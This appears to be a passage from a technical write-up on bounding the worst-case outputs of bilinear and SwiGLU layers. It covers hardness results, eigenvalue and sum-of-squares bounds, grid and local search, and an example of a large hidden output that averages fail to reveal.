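A SwiGLU layer with twice as many hidden units can therefore reproduce any bilinear layer exactly. The same holds for GEGLU, which uses GELU instead of swish, because GELU satisfies the same identity. Under SH, no polynomial-time method can bound the largest output of every two-layer SwiGLU network within a constant factor.

### Why the theorem gives no number for a given layer

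The theorem concerns matrices of growing size. Hopkins and Tiegel summarize the hardness result as ruling out approximation factors up to about 2^√(log n) for the norm, where n is the number of rows. If we replace n with d and ignore all constants, we can compare this expression with the factors that algorithms achieve.

| d | 2^√(log₂ d) | Eigenvalue bound, d^(1/4) | Hopkins and Tiegel, d^(1/8) |
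|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 11 | 8 | 2.8 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 2⁶⁴ | 256 | 65,536 | 256 |

For d = 4,096, the expression gives 11, although a simple algorithm already achieves 8. The two are consistent because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors that dominate at this size. The expression falls below d^(1/4) only when d exceeds 65,536, and below d^(1/8) only when d exceeds 2⁶⁴. A developer therefore can't use it to determine how accurately a fast method can bound a layer with a few thousand inputs.

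The size of the reduction leads to the same conclusion. If each prover's state has N entries and the reduction uses k copies, the complex matrix has N^(2k) columns, and converting it to real numbers doubles this. With a single copy, 4,096 columns allow at most five qubits per prover. Excluding a factor of 100 on the output takes 17 copies, so even one qubit per prover would require 2³⁵ columns, about 34 billion. Barak and colleagues' construction therefore does not exclude a factor of 100 for layers that anyone trains today.

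### One network instead of all networks

SH implies that hard matrices exist, but not that training produces them. The basic sum-of-squares relaxation is accurate for tall random matrices. Barak and colleagues found this notable because certifying bounds on random instances seems hard for superficially similar problems, such as finding the shortest vector in a lattice. Trained weights are neither random nor the output of a reduction from 3-SAT, so neither result settles how hard it is to bound a trained network.

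Developers also choose the weights, so they could add a penalty on the eigenvalue bound during training, or reject a network whose computed bound is too large and train another. The theorem rules out getting a good bound for every matrix, but a developer needs only one useful network with a good bound. Developers would have to test whether such a penalty makes the network less capable.

A particular network may also have a short proof of a good bound that no general method would find quickly. SH is an assumption about the time needed to decide satisfiability, not about the length of proofs. If every matrix had a polynomial-length certificate of a bound within a constant factor of T, every unsatisfiable formula would have a proof of length 2^(√n · poly log n). This would be remarkable but wouldn't contradict SH.

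Some researchers already write such proofs for individual models. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes the "compact proofs" approach, in which researchers try to bound a model's performance over all inputs with proofs that take little compute to verify. The first examples were small transformers that output the largest of k numbers, followed by models trained on modular addition and other group operations. A better understanding of a model's mechanism allowed a tighter proof or one that took less compute to verify. The main obstacle to larger models is that people have written these proofs by hand. The paper proposes deriving them from a crosscoder, a sparse dictionary of features trained on the model.

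### Restricting the inputs

If the inputs lie in a known r-dimensional subspace, we can use coordinates for that subspace to write A as a matrix with r columns. The eigenvalue bound on the output is then within a factor of r, and Hopkins and Tiegel's bound is within a factor of √r.

For greater accuracy when r is small, we can search a grid. Choose unit vectors such that every point on the sphere is within a distance η of one of them. A standard counting argument shows that (1 + 2/η)^r vectors are enough. If x is the best input and y is its nearest grid point, then

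‖Ay‖₄ ≥ ‖Ax‖₄ − ‖A(x−y)‖₄ ≥ (1−η)‖A‖₂→₄.

Dividing the largest value found by 1−η therefore gives a valid bound on the norm. With η = 0.1, the resulting bound is within a factor of 1.53 of the true output, while the factor for Hopkins and Tiegel's bound in five dimensions is √5, or about 2.2. The grid has about four million points in five dimensions, but about 1.7 · 10¹³ in ten.

The grid search needs a single small subspace for all the outputs. Pearce and colleagues found that in trained layers, a few eigenvectors explain much of the activity in one output direction. But different outputs may depend on different eigenvectors, so this low-rank structure doesn't guarantee such a subspace.

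Bounds for small neighbourhoods are easier too. If an input is within distance ρ of x₀, the triangle inequality bounds ‖Ax‖₄ by ‖Ax₀‖₄ + ρ‖A‖₂→₄. For d = 4,096, Hopkins and Tiegel's method overestimates the norm by a factor of at most 2.83. With ρ = 0.01, using their bound makes the second term less than 0.03 times the true norm, so even a rough bound for the whole sphere can give a useful one near a given input.

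*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes this local approach to attention. It starts from a finding about one input and bounds how much the attention scores, which are bilinear in the relevant vectors, can change nearby. It also uses the fact that attention weights sum to one, because treating them separately would allow impossible combinations. When normalization precedes the scores, as in GPT-2, the method tightens its bound with the identity Σ z_k² = d. The bound is still valid, but no longer exact for the set of inputs considered.

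### A layer with 4,096 inputs

For a layer with d = 4,096 inputs and any number of squaring units, the eigenvalue bound is at most 8 times the true norm, so it is at most 4,096 times the true output. We can compute it without forming the matrix M, which has d² rows. For m units, it equals the largest eigenvalue of the m × m matrix K with entries

K_ij = ⟨aᵢ,aⱼ⟩².

The guarantee is better for narrower layers. The eigenvalue bound never exceeds the Hölder bound σ²R², because (aᵢᵀSaᵢ)² ≤ ‖aᵢ‖₂²‖Saᵢ‖₂² for every symmetric matrix S, and the Hölder bound is at most √m times the true output. With m = 16,384 units, the eigenvalue bound is at most 128 times the true output.

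The bound may be much closer to the true maximum on a particular layer. Suppose the weights of the 16,384 units are random unit vectors. The diagonal entries of K are 1, and the others average 1/4,096, so each row adds up to about 1 + 16,383/4,096, or about 5. The largest eigenvalue of a matrix with nonnegative entries lies between its average and largest row sums, so the bound is also about 5. Using one unit's own weights as the input gives an output slightly above 1. The true maximum is therefore between 1 and about 5, so the bound is at most about five times too large.

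In general, let L be the output at any input we have found. Since L ≤ T ≤ B, the bound B is at most B/L times too large. Local search tries to increase L. Starting from a unit vector x, it computes

Σᵢ ⟨aᵢ,x⟩³aᵢ,

scales the result to length one and repeats. This vector points in the direction of the gradient. Because a sum of fourth powers is convex, a step never lowers the output. Each step takes about 134 million multiplications for this layer, which is fast enough to try many starting points. *Composition and tensor train structure in polynomial optimization* makes a similar comparison for its cubic network by plotting the certified range of the state beside randomly sampled trajectories.

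The eigenvalue computation also gives starting points for local search. If we arrange the top eigenvector of M as a symmetric matrix S, one of the eigenvectors of S gives an output of at least B/4,096. Hopkins and Tiegel's algorithm tests a list of inputs, and at least one of them always gives an output of at least 1/64 of their bound. Local search from these inputs may find much larger outputs.

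This could expose a hidden weakness. For example, if 100 of the random weight vectors are replaced with copies of a single unit vector b, the output at b is about 100. K then contains a 100-by-100 block of ones, which raises its largest eigenvalue to about 100 as well. The corresponding eigenvector is concentrated on the 100 altered units and leads directly to b. Comparing B with L shows that the bound is almost exact.

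The change barely affects averages. The average output over the unit sphere depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors, so it is about 0.003 both before and after. The similarity between the two networks, by the measure of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, is about 0.9998, although the largest output has risen at least twentyfold.

The opposite happens in a layer with far more than d² units and independent standard normal weights. Its output divided by the number of units is about 3 at every unit-norm input, so local search finds nothing larger. But for d = 4,096, the eigenvalue bound is roughly 1,366 times that value, and Hopkins and Tiegel's bound is 37 times that value. Someone who had only the search result and the bounds couldn't tell whether the bounds are loose or the search has missed an input with a much larger output.

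The basic sum-of-squares relaxation would settle the question for this layer with a bound close to 3. Its semidefinite program uses a symmetric matrix with a row for each unordered pair of inputs, including each input paired with itself. For 4,096 inputs, the matrix has about 8.4 million rows, and storing the whole matrix at eight bytes per entry would take about 560 terabytes.
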